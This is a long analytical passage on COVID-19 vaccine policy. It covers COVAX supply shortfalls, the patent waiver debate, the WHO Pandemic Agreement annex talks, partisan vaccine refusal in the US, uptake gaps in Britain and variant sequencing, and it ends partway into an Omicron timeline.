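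COVAX could have done more to protect its supply. The Center for Global Development's review found that COVAX had underestimated the risk of export bans and had little money to pay for factories outside India. It also turned down some manufacturers' offers because the prices were higher than those of childhood vaccines, although lower than what rich countries were paying. This was a false economy, given Castillo and colleagues' estimate that early capacity was worth thousands of dollars per course.

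### Was there enough vaccine?

Limited production caused some of the shortage. Before the pandemic, the world used about 3.5 billion vaccine doses a year, excluding seasonal influenza vaccines. In September 2021 COVAX cut its forecast for the year by a quarter, to 1.425 billion doses. Gavi's *COVAX* attributes the cut to problems at factories making the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines and to export restrictions. UNICEF's *Joint COVAX statement on supply forecast for 2021 and early 2022* adds that some companies applied late for regulatory approval. COVAX fell more than 400 million doses short of even the reduced forecast.

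However, the poorest countries needed very little of the world's output. About 8% of people live in low-income countries, or some 630 million. Two doses for a fifth of them would have been

630 million × 0.20 × 2 ≈ 250 million doses

By 25 October 2021, manufacturers had delivered over 7.8 billion doses worldwide, so low-income countries could have met the COVAX target with about 3% of them. In the first weeks of 2021, production was so low that sending a dose abroad meant a noticeably longer wait for someone at high risk at home. By the autumn, when some rich countries were giving boosters and vaccinating children, the shortage in the poorest countries resulted from choices about who received doses.

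### From the airport to the arm

Some donated doses arrived too close to their expiry date to be used. If a country can give 50,000 injections a day and receives 5 million doses that expire in 60 days, it can use 3 million at most, and the rest are wasted. It could have used all 5 million if they had arrived in monthly batches. Short-dated donations were therefore a failure of planning by donors, who tended to give doses away only after deciding they did not need them.

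Many health services were also unprepared for large deliveries. Itad's *Lessons from COVAX* (2026) reports shortages of cold storage, trained staff and operating funds, and finds that money for delivery came late or with too many restrictions. COVAX had expected other funders to pay for delivery, and raised more money for it only when they did not. No single organisation was responsible for the whole chain from factory to patient.

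Supply eased in 2022, which gives a rough test of how much these problems mattered. At the start of that year, coverage was below 10% in 34 of the poorer countries that COVAX served. By October, only about one in ten low-income countries had fully vaccinated 40% of their people (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities*). By then, the main limit in many places must have been delivery and demand rather than supply. More doses in early 2021 would have helped much more where clinics could use them quickly than elsewhere.

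Refusal is the hardest cause to measure. Gavi notes that demand fell after Omicron because people felt less at risk. A campaign in early 2021 would have reached people when they had more reason to want the vaccine, so late supply partly caused the weak demand.

### The patent waiver

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend its rules on patents, trade secrets and other intellectual property for COVID-19 products. The United States backed the idea for vaccines in May 2021, while the European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted it. In June 2022 the WTO's members agreed on a much narrower measure, which for five years made it easier for developing countries to override patents on COVID-19 vaccines.

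Supporters of a waiver argued that a company will not spend heavily on a factory if a patent holder can sue it. WTO rules already let governments override patents in an emergency, but each government has to do so separately for each product, and an mRNA vaccine can involve many patents with different owners. Supporters also hoped that the threat of a waiver would push companies to license their vaccines more widely. Watson and colleagues are among the researchers who want companies to share intellectual property and manufacturing knowledge faster in future.

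Opponents replied that patents were not limiting supply. A patent describes an invention but usually leaves out much of what a factory needs to know, such as how to get the same result in a large tank as in a small one. New producers would also have competed with existing ones for scarce lipids, filters and glass vials. Drug companies added that weaker patents would discourage investment before the next pandemic, although this argument is less convincing for vaccines that governments had largely paid for or bought in advance.

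In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its own COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet nobody brought a copy of its vaccine to market in 2021. This suggests that know-how was a bigger obstacle than patents, but it is not conclusive, because the promise did not cover other companies' patents. Scientists at Afrigen, a South African company working with WHO, reproduced Moderna's vaccine in the laboratory by early 2022 without Moderna's help. This took them months, and they were still far from large-scale production.

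The Serum Institute is a better example of what could have worked. With support from Gavi and the Gates Foundation, AstraZeneca gave the institute a licence and taught it the process, and the institute became one of the world's largest producers. Such transfers were difficult even with willing partners. COVAX set up a special team to deal with the problems and bought materials such as medical glass centrally.

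Know-how and materials probably limited production more than patents did in 2021, so a waiver alone would have added few doses that year. But companies also chose to withhold know-how, and governments that paid for vaccines in 2020 could have made their funding conditional on training other manufacturers. They would have needed to set that condition in 2020, because manufacturers that started training in mid-2021 would have produced little before 2022.

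### What unequal sharing cost

The table shows Watson and colleagues' modelled results for a world in which countries met the COVAX and WHO targets. The COVAX target applied only to the poorer countries eligible for donor-funded doses.

| | COVAX target (20%) | WHO target (40%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Countries that missed the target | 41 | 96 |
| Extra deaths averted, worldwide | 156,900 | 599,300 |
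| Extra deaths averted, lower-middle-income countries | 75,540 | 347,500 |
| Extra deaths averted, low-income countries | 81,750 | 200,000 |
| Increase in deaths averted, low-income countries | 45% | 111% |

The 45% is an increase over the 180,300 deaths that vaccines averted in low-income countries, not a share of all deaths there. The model's estimate of total deaths in these countries is about 1.09 million up to December 2021, so meeting the COVAX target would have prevented roughly 8% of those deaths, and meeting the WHO target about 18%.

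These figures are small next to the 19.8 million deaths that vaccines prevented worldwide, as estimated with the same model. One reason is that the targets were well below what rich countries achieved. Low-income countries also have young populations, so a smaller share of infected people die. Finally, the model scales up each country's actual campaign without moving its start date, so countries that started late give most of their extra doses after the worst waves.

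Gozzi and colleagues estimated that 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries would each have avoided between 54% and 94% of their COVID-19 deaths in the year to 1 October 2021 if they had vaccinated people at the same daily rate per head as the United States. This would have prevented about 149,000 deaths in Indonesia and about 1,700 in Rwanda. At the European Union's rate, the range was about 40% to 90%.

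The researchers then kept each country's actual number of doses but moved the start of its campaign to 14 December 2020, when the United States began. The earlier start alone avoided between 6% and 50% of deaths. Morocco gained most in percentage terms because it had a good supply of vaccine and had started about two months after the United States. Zambia started four months late but gained less because it had few doses.

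Poorer countries could not all have reached the American rate at once. By October 2021 richer countries had given more than one dose per person, compared with about 0.4 in lower-middle-income countries and 0.04 in low-income ones. Raising both groups to one dose per person would have taken roughly 2.5 billion more doses, about a third of all those delivered by late October. The first scenario therefore measures the gap but is a poor guide to how many lives a realistic plan would have saved. The second needed far fewer doses, though it needed them in the months when supply was scarcest.

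Both studies hold behaviour constant, so they probably overstate the benefit of extra doses. Neither subtracts the deaths that might have followed in rich countries if the extra doses had come from their supply. There would have been many such deaths in January 2021, when older people there were still waiting to be vaccinated, and very few by the autumn.

Richer countries caused only some of the delays. Brazil has an excellent record of mass vaccination, but poor coordination by the federal government slowed its COVID-19 campaign. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* (Ferreira, Marquitti and colleagues, 2022) estimates that reaching each level of coverage eight weeks sooner would have saved about 47,000 more people over 60 by the end of August 2021. The scenario still starts on 17 January, when Brazil's campaign actually began, so it assumes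 that the country had eight weeks' worth of vaccine ready on the first day, which would have required much earlier orders.

### Why leaders hoarded, and what might change it

Gavi argues that hoarding is predictable because governments will always protect their own citizens first. A leader with spare doses faces a choice that can be written as a simple rule:

share if w × A + B > H

A leader should share doses when wA + B is greater than H. H is the number of deaths the doses would prevent at home, A is the number they would prevent abroad, and w is the weight the leader gives to a foreign life compared with a citizen's. B is the benefit to the home country from sharing, such as safer trade or a lower risk of new variants, expressed in lives at home. Suppose that 10 million doses would prevent 200 deaths among young adults at home or 8,000 among older people abroad. If B is zero, the leader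 should share them whenever w is above 200/8,000, or 1/40.

Most voters would probably say that a foreigner's life is worth more than a fortieth of a neighbour's. But people abroad can't vote in the donor country's elections, and the news there will cover citizens who die waiting for a dose. Leaders in 2021 also did not know whether they would need boosters, so they had reason to overestimate H. B also depends on what other countries do, because one country's gift does little to stop new variants if the others keep their doses. Each country therefore has an incentive to wait for the rest.

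COVAX tried to get around this by giving richer countries a stake in the pool. More than 190 countries and territories took part, but the wealthiest could still sign their own contracts. Many did and kept the pool as a backup, while the other participants relied on it as their main supply.

More production would help most, because H falls quickly once a country has vaccinated its older people. Money available on the first day of a pandemic would let a successor to COVAX order at the same time as rich governments. Gavi also wants contracts that require manufacturers to supply poorer countries alongside richer ones, not after them. Such contracts would take the decision away from leaders when they are under most pressure to hoard. They would not stop a government from blocking exports, so factories would still be needed in several regions, particularly in Africa. Gavi doubts that promises made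 in calm times can guarantee how governments behave in a crisis.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states make decisions, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It is legally binding on countries that join, but none can sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. According to Think Global Health, the Agreement is the first international treaty to oblige countries to work towards spreading the manufacture of medical products more widely.

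The annex would set the terms on which countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and, in return, get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Under the Agreement, participating manufacturers should aim to make 20% of their output available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. A fifth of the vaccine doses delivered by 25 October 2021 would have been about 1.56 billion, but COVAX had delivered just over 400 million by then.

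A country shares its sample or sequence at the start of an outbreak, but the vaccines it gets in return arrive months later, if at all. South Africa shared its early findings on Omicron and promptly faced travel bans. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries* that developing countries therefore want companies to sign binding contracts when they gain access to samples or sequences. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly all the regional groups raised the issue of contracts when talks resumed in September.

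African countries have proposed a "federated model" that keeps samples and data under national or regional control. To use them, a manufacturer would have to accept an access agreement with the country or region and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, quotes Algeria, speaking for the African group, as rejecting "access by design and benefit by convenience".

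Their worry is reasonable after 2021, but the proposal could delay vaccines. Moderna settled its vaccine design two days after Chinese scientists shared the genome openly, with no contract to negotiate. If companies had to agree terms during an outbreak, two weeks of negotiation could hold up the vaccine for everybody by two weeks. Contracts signed before any outbreak would avoid most of this problem. Countries can also keep only limited control over a sequence, because companies may find the same one elsewhere. Pakistan's delegate acknowledged this argument but replied that countries share faster when they can see what they will get back.

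Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. In September they were still discussing basic questions, such as which pathogens the system would cover and which laboratories and databases would take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Another round in November ended without a finished text. The countries now aim to complete the annex for the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

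The United States is outside these talks. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from WHO and stop negotiating the Agreement. An American company could still sign a contract with WHO, but the treaty would not bind the American government if it restricted exports. This is a serious gap because Moderna and Pfizer are based in the United States.

Instead, the US government has negotiated its own health agreements with around two dozen African countries since late 2025, after abolishing its main aid agency. Campaigners fear that it is using health aid to obtain sensitive data and favourable terms on natural resources, according to allAfrica's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026). Some of the agreements also cover biological specimens. *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* (Zimba, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Zambia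 was preparing to sign a version without its specimen-sharing clauses. In December, *A Closer Look* (Patnaik, 2026) still listed specimen-sharing provisions in the publicly available agreements with Nigeria and Zambia. If such clauses take effect widely, the United States could get samples without joining the WHO system, and African governments would lose some of their bargaining power in Geneva.

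## Vaccine refusal and the party gap in the United States

In the spring of 2021, while most African countries were waiting for vaccines, the United States had more than it could use. By 19 April every state had opened vaccination to all adults, and the doses were free. Yet in October, a survey by the health research organisation KFF (2021) found that 27% of American adults had still not had a dose. Some of them could not easily reach a clinic or take time off work, but most did not want the vaccine. In the country as a whole, vaccination was now limited mainly by acceptance rather than supply.

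### How the gap opened

In February and March 2021, Republican and Democratic counties had almost the same vaccination rates, according to ACA Signups' *A Full Year of U.S. COVID Vaccinations by Partisan Lean*. Doses were so scarce that supply limited the pace of vaccination everywhere. The gap began to grow in early April, when all adults became eligible and differences in demand started to affect vaccination rates.

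In KFF's September 2021 survey, 90% of Democrats had received at least one dose, compared with 68% of independents and 58% of Republicans (Advisory Board, 2021). County records show a smaller gap. *The Red/Blue Divide in COVID-19 Vaccination Rates* (Kates, Tolbert and Orgera, 2021) found that vaccination rates were 12.9 percentage points higher in counties that voted for Joe Biden in 2020 than in those that voted for Donald Trump. KFF's *The Red/Blue Divide in COVID-19 Vaccination Rates Continues* (2022) put the gap at 13.2 points in January 2022, up from less than 9 in June 2021. The last two rows of the table come from later KFF surveys.

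| Date | Measure | Democrats or Biden counties | Republicans or Trump counties |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| September 2021 | Adults with at least one dose | 90% | 58% |
| September 2021 | County residents fully vaccinated | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| January 2022 | County residents fully vaccinated | 65% | 52% |
| Late 2023 | Adults who had ever had a dose | 91% | 66% |
| Late 2023 | Adults who had taken that autumn's updated vaccine | 32% | 12% |

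The gap between counties is smaller because every county contains voters of both parties. County rates are also lower, since they include children and count only people who had completed the vaccine course.

Racial gaps in vaccination closed between May and August 2021, while the party gap kept growing. In May, 65% of white adults had received at least one dose, compared with 57% of Hispanic adults and 56% of Black adults. By late August, a Pew Research Center survey found that 72% of white adults, 76% of Hispanic adults and 70% of Black adults had done so. Republicans and people who leaned Republican made up 42% of unvaccinated adults in April and 60% by October. Party affiliation predicted vaccination better than age, race, education or insurance status did.

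Even so, 59% of Republicans and Republican leaners had taken the vaccine by then. Those who had behaved much like other vaccinated people afterwards. In January 2022, 37% of fully vaccinated people in Trump counties had received a booster, the same share as in Biden counties.

### How uptake limits the benefit

A vaccine's effect on the death toll depends on how well it works and how many people take it. Lin, Demirhan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of Australia's mass vaccination campaigns*, studied people aged 50 and over in New South Wales from August 2021 to July 2022. Unvaccinated people died of COVID-19 at 7.7 times the rate of people with two doses. If the vaccine caused that whole difference, two doses cut the COVID-19 death rate among those who took them by about 87% (1 − 1/7.7).

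Take a million people at high risk, and suppose that a wave of infection would kill 1% of them without a vaccine. If a share u of them take it and it does not affect how widely the virus spreads, then

deaths = 10,000 × [(1 − u) + u/7.7]

| Uptake | Deaths among the unvaccinated | Deaths among the vaccinated | Total deaths | Deaths prevented |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 4,000 | 780 | 4,780 | 5,220 |
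| 80% | 2,000 | 1,040 | 3,040 | 6,960 |
| 95% | 500 | 1,230 | 1,730 | 8,270 |

At 95% uptake, most of the people who die are vaccinated, even though the vaccine works as well as it does at lower uptake. Lin and colleagues warn that such figures can make vaccination look useless.

The example also lets us compare persuasion with better technology. At 60% uptake, a perfect vaccine would save 780 more lives, while raising uptake to 80% would save 1,740. At 95% uptake, a perfect vaccine would save 1,230 more, while persuading everyone who still refused would save about 435. In this model, raising uptake to 100% would save more lives than perfecting the vaccine whenever current uptake is below the vaccine's efficacy against death, here 87%. In September 2021, uptake was slightly above 87% among American Democrats and far below it among Republicans.

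### Deaths in Republican and Democratic counties

From May 2021, counties where Trump had won at least 60% of the vote had 2.26 times the COVID-19 death rate of counties where Biden had won at least 60%, according to an NPR analysis reproduced in Genetic Literacy Project's *Trump-voting Republican counties suffered more than twice the death rate from COVID* (2022). About 81% of adults in the Biden counties had taken the vaccine, 21 percentage points more than in the Trump counties.

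That difference in uptake is probably too small to explain the whole gap in deaths. With the Australian death rates and equal exposure to the virus, uptake of 60% instead of 81% would make the death rate 1.6 times as high. Even if the vaccine prevented every death, the ratio would be only 2.1 (40% unvaccinated against 19%). Strongly Republican counties must also have differed in other ways, such as the age and health of their residents or the precautions they took.

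Republican areas also had higher death rates before anyone could get a vaccine. *Associations between governor political affiliation and COVID-19 cases and deaths* found that the death rate in states with Republican governors was 1.22 times that in states with Democratic governors in mid-July 2020, and 1.74 times by the end of September. Between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had up to three times the death rate of Democratic-leaning ones, according to *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*. County data also cannot show which residents died, so the extra deaths in a Republican county could in principle all be among its Democrats.

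### Following individual voters

Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, avoided that problem by matching death records to the 2017 voter files of Florida and Ohio. They identified each person's party by registration in Florida and by recent primary voting in Ohio, and left out independents and supporters of smaller parties. Their data covered 538,159 people who died at age 25 or over between January 2018 and December 2021.

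The researchers used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to predict how many people in each party, age group and county would have died each week without the pandemic. They then compared Republicans and Democrats of the same age in the same state and week. The final column of the table shows the difference after these adjustments.

| Period | Republican excess deaths | Democratic excess deaths | Adjusted difference, percentage points (95% interval) |
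|---|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 (−2.5 to 0.3) |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 (6.0 to 9.3) |
| Whole period | 22.1% | 18.5% | 2.8 (1.6 to 3.7) |

Before all adults could get a vaccine, Republicans and Democrats had about the same excess mortality. Afterwards, the Republican rate was 43% higher than the Democratic rate. The gap appeared in the summer of 2021 and widened in the autumn. It was largest in counties where few people were vaccinated and almost absent where most were.

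The timing of the gap is the best evidence that vaccination mattered. A lasting difference between the parties, such as in income or obesity, should also have produced a gap in the winter of 2020–21, before most people could be vaccinated. Vaccination could also explain the gap's size. If 95% of older Democrats and 88% of older Republicans were vaccinated, and the Australian death rates applied, the Republican death rate would be 35% higher than the Democratic one.

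But Wallace and colleagues did not know who had taken the vaccine or what anyone had died of, so they could not show that refusal caused the gap. Republicans may have taken fewer precautions against the Delta variant, which arrived at about the same time. Some findings also fit the vaccine explanation poorly. The gap was mainly in Ohio, and in Florida it was small and mostly not statistically significant. Over the whole period, Democrats aged 65 to 74 had higher excess mortality than Republicans of that age. The death records covered about 83.5% of American deaths, and one party's deaths could have been missing more often than the other's.

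Conservatives' health was also getting worse for other reasons. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (Elder and O'Brian, 2026) followed Americans who were mostly in their early forties by 2021. Between 2020 and 2022, people who called themselves very conservative were 1.14 percentage points more likely to die of disease than people who called themselves very liberal. Deaths from causes other than COVID-19 accounted for about 0.8 points of that gap. These numbers are small and uncertain. People in their forties also rarely died of COVID-19, so its share of the gap would be different among the elderly. Still, some of the excess deaths in Florida and Ohio may have been unrelated to vaccines. But a slow decline in health does not easily explain a gap that opened within months, and vaccine refusal remains the most likely main cause.

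### How many deaths could vaccination have prevented?

Jia and colleagues (2023) estimated that vaccination could have prevented at least 232,000 deaths among unvaccinated American adults in the 15 months from the end of May 2021. That was about half of the 457,000 COVID-19 deaths in their data. The method gives unvaccinated people the death rate of vaccinated people:

preventable deaths = Σ (r_u − r_v) × N_u

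In each period, r_u and r_v are the death rates of unvaccinated and vaccinated people, and N_u is the number of unvaccinated people.

Lin and colleagues object that this ignores waning immunity, so it probably overstates the benefit of vaccinating everyone early. In their data from New South Wales, the estimate of deaths that earlier vaccination would have prevented fell from 930 to 440 when they allowed for waning.

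The same correction would probably be smaller for the United States. People in New South Wales had mostly been vaccinated in the second half of 2021, so their low death rate reflected recent protection. Many vaccinated Americans had received their doses in the spring of 2021, so their death rate the following winter already reflected some waning. But the vaccinated group included people who had since received boosters, which makes the first two doses look more effective than they were.

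The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that vaccinating more people would not have reduced infections among everyone else. Researchers at Brown University and Microsoft estimated that there were about 319,000 preventable deaths from January 2021 to April 2022. Their estimate starts earlier, when many adults could not yet get a dose.

An estimate of roughly 200,000 deaths is therefore reasonable for the period when vaccines were plentiful, but not all of those deaths were due to refusal. Only 61% of Americans under 65 without health insurance had ever had a dose by late 2023, a lower share than among Republicans. The vaccine was free, but many uninsured people have no regular doctor, and some may have feared getting a bill or losing pay.

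### Why people declined

In a KFF poll in September 2020, before any vaccine was available, most Republicans said they would not take one. Trump was in office and his government was paying for the vaccines, so opposition to President Biden cannot have been the original cause. Trump's advice to get vaccinated had limited influence. Some of the crowd booed when he recommended the vaccine at a rally in Alabama in August 2021.

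Republicans also saw less danger in the virus. In October 2021, 88% of unvaccinated Republicans thought the news exaggerated the pandemic, and only 11% worried about falling ill. Vaccinated Republicans were closer in their views to unvaccinated Republicans than to vaccinated Democrats. Among vaccinated Republicans, 54% thought the news exaggerated the pandemic and 73% called vaccination a personal choice, while 81% of vaccinated Democrats called it everyone's responsibility.

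Distrust of health agencies grew during the vaccination campaign. Between December 2020 and April 2022, the share of Republicans who trusted the CDC for vaccine information fell from 57% to 41%, and the share who trusted Anthony Fauci fell from 47% to 25%. The agencies had already reversed their advice on masks, but the timing suggests that arguments over the vaccines caused much of the decline.

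Within the United States, general trust between people seems to have mattered less for COVID-19 deaths than party did. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Marziali, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) compared counties using surveys from 2002 to 2018. By October 2021, counties that scored 0.1 higher on a trust scale from 0 to 1 had about 2.5 fewer COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, while counties where the Republican vote was 10 points higher had 33 more. However, the trust scores came from an average of only 29 people per county, and such noisy data tend to understate a real link.

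Misinformation was common, but its effect is harder to measure. In 2023, 65% of adults had heard the claim that the vaccines had caused thousands of sudden deaths in healthy people. In an experiment by Loomba and colleagues (2021), seeing false claims about the vaccines reduced the share of American volunteers who said they would definitely get vaccinated by about 6 percentage points. Allen and colleagues (2024) estimated that accurate but misleading stories on Facebook, such as a news report about a doctor who died after a dose, did far more harm than posts fact-checkers had marked as false, because many more people saw the stories.

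Some fears about vaccine safety had a real basis. In April 2021 American officials paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days after six women among nearly seven million recipients developed a rare type of blood clot.

### What changed people's minds

Reminders helped people who were already willing. Dai and colleagues (2021) sent text messages to patients of a Los Angeles health system soon after they became eligible, and raised vaccination by 3.6 percentage points. Rabb and colleagues (2022) texted 142,000 people in Rhode Island who were still unvaccinated in May and June 2021, and found no detectable effect.

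Payments produced a similar pattern. In Sweden, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2021) offered people about $24 to get vaccinated, which raised uptake by 4.2 percentage points from about 72%. In California, Jacobson and colleagues (2022) offered $10 or $50 to people who had remained unvaccinated for months, and the payments made no difference to uptake.

Messages from trusted politicians showed more promise. Pink and colleagues (2021) found that unvaccinated Republicans who saw Republican leaders endorse the vaccine were about 6% more willing to take it than those who saw a neutral video. Larsen and colleagues (2023) measured actual vaccinations. They ran online advertisements of Trump's endorsement in about 1,000 randomly chosen counties with low uptake, and estimated that the advertisements led to about 100 extra first doses per county, at around $1 per dose. That is cheap, but the total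 of about 100,000 doses would have reached only a tiny share of the Americans who were still unvaccinated.

Fear seems to have led more people to get vaccinated than any campaign did. More than a third of those vaccinated in the summer of 2021 gave reasons such as full local hospitals or knowing someone who had fallen ill or died, according to Fortune's *The political divide between the vaxxed and unvaxxed is widening* (2021).

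Mandates had the largest effects. Karaivanov and colleagues (2022) estimated that requiring proof of vaccination in places such as restaurants had, by the end of October 2021, raised uptake by up to 5 percentage points in Canada's provinces, 5 in Germany, 8 in France and 12 in Italy. These were not randomised trials, but vaccinations rose sharply as soon as governments announced the rules. In the United States, the meat company Tyson Foods required vaccination in August 2021, and the vaccinated share of its workers rose from under half to 96% in about three months.

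The Biden administration tried to make large employers require vaccination or regular testing, but the Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022. The British Academy's *Understanding Vaccine Hesitancy Amongst Frontline Workers* reports that the American and British governments later moved away from mandates because of political polarisation in the United States and severe shortages of health and care staff in Britain. The main argument against mandates is that they may turn reluctance into lasting hostility. Estimates of uptake over weeks or months cannot test whether this happens.

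### Unequal uptake in Britain

Britain's main parties all supported the vaccine, and uptake was higher than in the United States. Hallett reports that by July 2021 almost 87% of adults in England, about 90% in Scotland and Wales, and nearly 82% in Northern Ireland had received at least one dose. She found lower uptake in poorer areas and some ethnic minority communities.

*Praise for Covid vaccine roll-out* (Tonkin, 2026) reports the Inquiry's finding that, among people aged 50 and over, 96% of white British people had had a dose by 27 June 2021, compared with about 81% of people of Pakistani or Chinese background, 76% of Black African people and 67% of Black Caribbean people. National uptake figures don't show these differences. If everyone had faced the same risk of infection and the Australian death rates had applied, the death rate would have been two and a half times as high at 67% uptake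 as at 96%.

Hallett attributes the gap to worries about safety, false information online and distrust of authority. She calls the disparities "predictable" in her report, according to Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 4 report* (2026), by lawyers for bereaved families and people injured by vaccines. Two of her five recommendations are that governments plan targeted campaigns with local communities and measure which efforts raise uptake. Such measurement would help because most of the good trials so far come from other countries.

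Poor access caused some of the British gap. The health service used family doctors' records to send invitations, so people without a registered doctor were easy to miss. Sardar and Moodie, in *MPCAG welcome UK Covid-19 Inquiry findings on migrant barriers to vaccine access*, describe evidence that doctors' practices had rejected a fifth of a sample of applications from vulnerable migrants, mostly for missing paperwork that the rules did not require. Some migrants also feared that the health service would pass their details to the immigration authorities. Sardar and Moodie, who represented migrants' groups at the Inquiry, want a permanent legal ban on this data-sharing. The Inquiry asked only for clearer reassurance, which will convince few people while the sharing remains legal.

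England also made vaccination compulsory for care home staff in November 2021 and dropped the rule four months later. The Inquiry found that this decision was "political and not led by clinical advice", according to Newswav's *Lack of trust in government triggered vaccine disinformation during Covid pandemic*. By the time the rule ended, Omicron had shown that vaccinated staff could still easily infect residents, which removed much of the case for compulsion.

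### Would a better vaccine have helped?

The vaccines of 2021 protected against severe illness for much longer than they protected against infection. A vaccine that blocked transmission for years would also have protected people who refused it, because they would have met fewer infected people. To stop an epidemic by vaccination alone,

uptake needed = (1 − 1/R₀) / e

where e is the share of transmission that the vaccine prevents. With England's first-wave R₀ of 2.8 and a vaccine that blocked 90% of transmission, 71% of the whole population would have had to take it. Lin and colleagues put R₀ above 5 for Delta and Omicron, which raises the requirement to at least 89%. The United States was far below that, and children under 12 could not get a vaccine until November 2021.

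Such a vaccine could have saved many lives even if it had not stopped Delta. If 60% of the population had taken it, R would have fallen from 5 to 2.3, and immunity from past infections would have lowered it further. The vaccine might also have persuaded some doubters, since in September 2021 many unvaccinated Americans took the rise in cases as a sign that the existing vaccines were not working as well as promised. But most Republican reluctance came before that disappointment, so a better vaccine would probably have done more to reduce the harm from refusal than to reduce refusal itself.

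Nobody knew how to make such a vaccine in 2020, so its absence was a technical bottleneck. Low uptake of the existing vaccine was mainly a governance bottleneck, because officials had failed to win enough trust, though they could not have won over everyone. A technical advance could have partly made up for that failure.

### American policy and trust since 2023

By late 2023 most Americans had some immunity, and only 20% of adults had taken the updated vaccine released that September. Among previously vaccinated people who had not taken it, two-thirds of Republicans said one reason was that they weren't worried about catching COVID-19. Half of Democrats said they had been too busy, which is a much easier problem to solve.

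The federal government has since narrowed its advice. In May 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the CDC would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In August the FDA limited the updated vaccines to people aged 65 or older and younger people with a condition that raises their risk. In October the CDC replaced its general recommendation with advice to decide individually after talking to a doctor or pharmacist.

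The new rules are partly defensible. A healthy young adult who has had both the vaccine and the virus gains little from another dose, and Britain already offered boosters only to people at higher risk. But pregnancy raises the risk from COVID-19, and under the new rules some Americans who wanted a vaccine initially needed a prescription, which made access a constraint again for them. Several states began issuing their own recommendations.

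Trust has also fallen on both sides. In 2023, 63% of adults trusted the CDC for vaccine information, according to KFF. By September 2025 that had fallen to about half in KFF's surveys, and this time most of the fall was among Democrats. Many more adults, 82% in 2023, trusted their own doctors. Doctors are therefore the most promising messengers for a future campaign, but they too have begun to lose trust on the right. In a 2024 survey of 21,751 Americans, Elder and O’Brian found that Republicans trusted their own doctors less than Democrats did, and were less likely to follow their advice. The difference was only about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

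## Variant sequencing and the travel bans on southern Africa

The coronavirus picks up small genetic changes as it spreads, and by late 2021 it had changed considerably since scientists designed the first vaccines against it. Most changes make no difference, but some help the virus spread faster or escape existing immunity. Genomic surveillance, the routine sequencing of virus samples, can reveal variants with these changes before they cause a large wave. In November 2021 laboratories in Botswana and South Africa found the Omicron variant and quickly reported it. Within days at least 30 countries had restricted travel to or from South Africa, according to OFM's *SA tourism industry loses over R1bn*.

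### How scientists find a variant

Surveillance starts with swabs from ordinary tests. A laboratory picks some of the positive samples, ideally at random, and reads the virus's genome, which is about 30,000 letters long. Staff upload the sequence to a shared database, usually GISAID, which held about 9.5 million coronavirus genomes by March 2022. Software then compares the sequence with earlier genomes and places it on a family tree. Scientists give each distinct branch a label in the Pango naming system, such as B.1.1.529. If the variant seems to spread faster, cause worse illness or make vaccines, drugs or tests less effective, WHO can declare it a variant of concern and name it after a Greek letter.

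One common PCR test checks for three parts of the virus, including one in the spike gene. The main early form of Omicron has a deletion that causes the test to miss the spike part but still detect the other two. Laboratories can therefore identify likely cases from routine test results and sequence those first.

### How many samples are enough?

If a variant makes up a share P of cases and a laboratory sequences n cases chosen at random, the chance of missing it completely is (1 − P)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching a variant that makes up 1% of cases, that has to equal 0.05:

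n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.01) ≈ 298.1

The laboratory therefore needs 299 good sequences a week. *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance* (Wohl, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula and assumes that 80% of samples yield a usable genome, so the laboratory has to start with 299 / 0.8, or about 374 samples. This number hardly depends on a country's population, so surveillance is a heavier burden for small countries.

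European guidelines recommended about 1,500 samples a week for a variant at the same 1% level in places with 50,000 to 100,000 positive samples, according to *Challenges of SARS-CoV-2 genomic surveillance in India during low positivity rate scenario*. The larger number is about right for measuring the variant's share to within half a percentage point, which is harder than finding it once:

n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,521

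A country that can sequence only 30 samples a week has a 95% chance of detecting a variant only once the variant makes up 9.5% of cases. If the variant's share doubles every four days, it takes about two weeks to rise from 1% to 9.5%.

These calculations assume a random sample. A variant that produces more virus in each patient is easier to find, because more of its samples are good enough to sequence. In an example by Wohl and colleagues, this reduces the number of samples needed to detect a variant at 2% prevalence from 149 to 109. But if a variant is confined to a province that sends in no samples, sequencing more samples from elsewhere will not detect it.

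### Omicron, day by day

Most of the dates in the table come from *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022), written by the scientists who found the variant.

| November 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | A patient in South Africa gives the country's earliest known Omicron sample |
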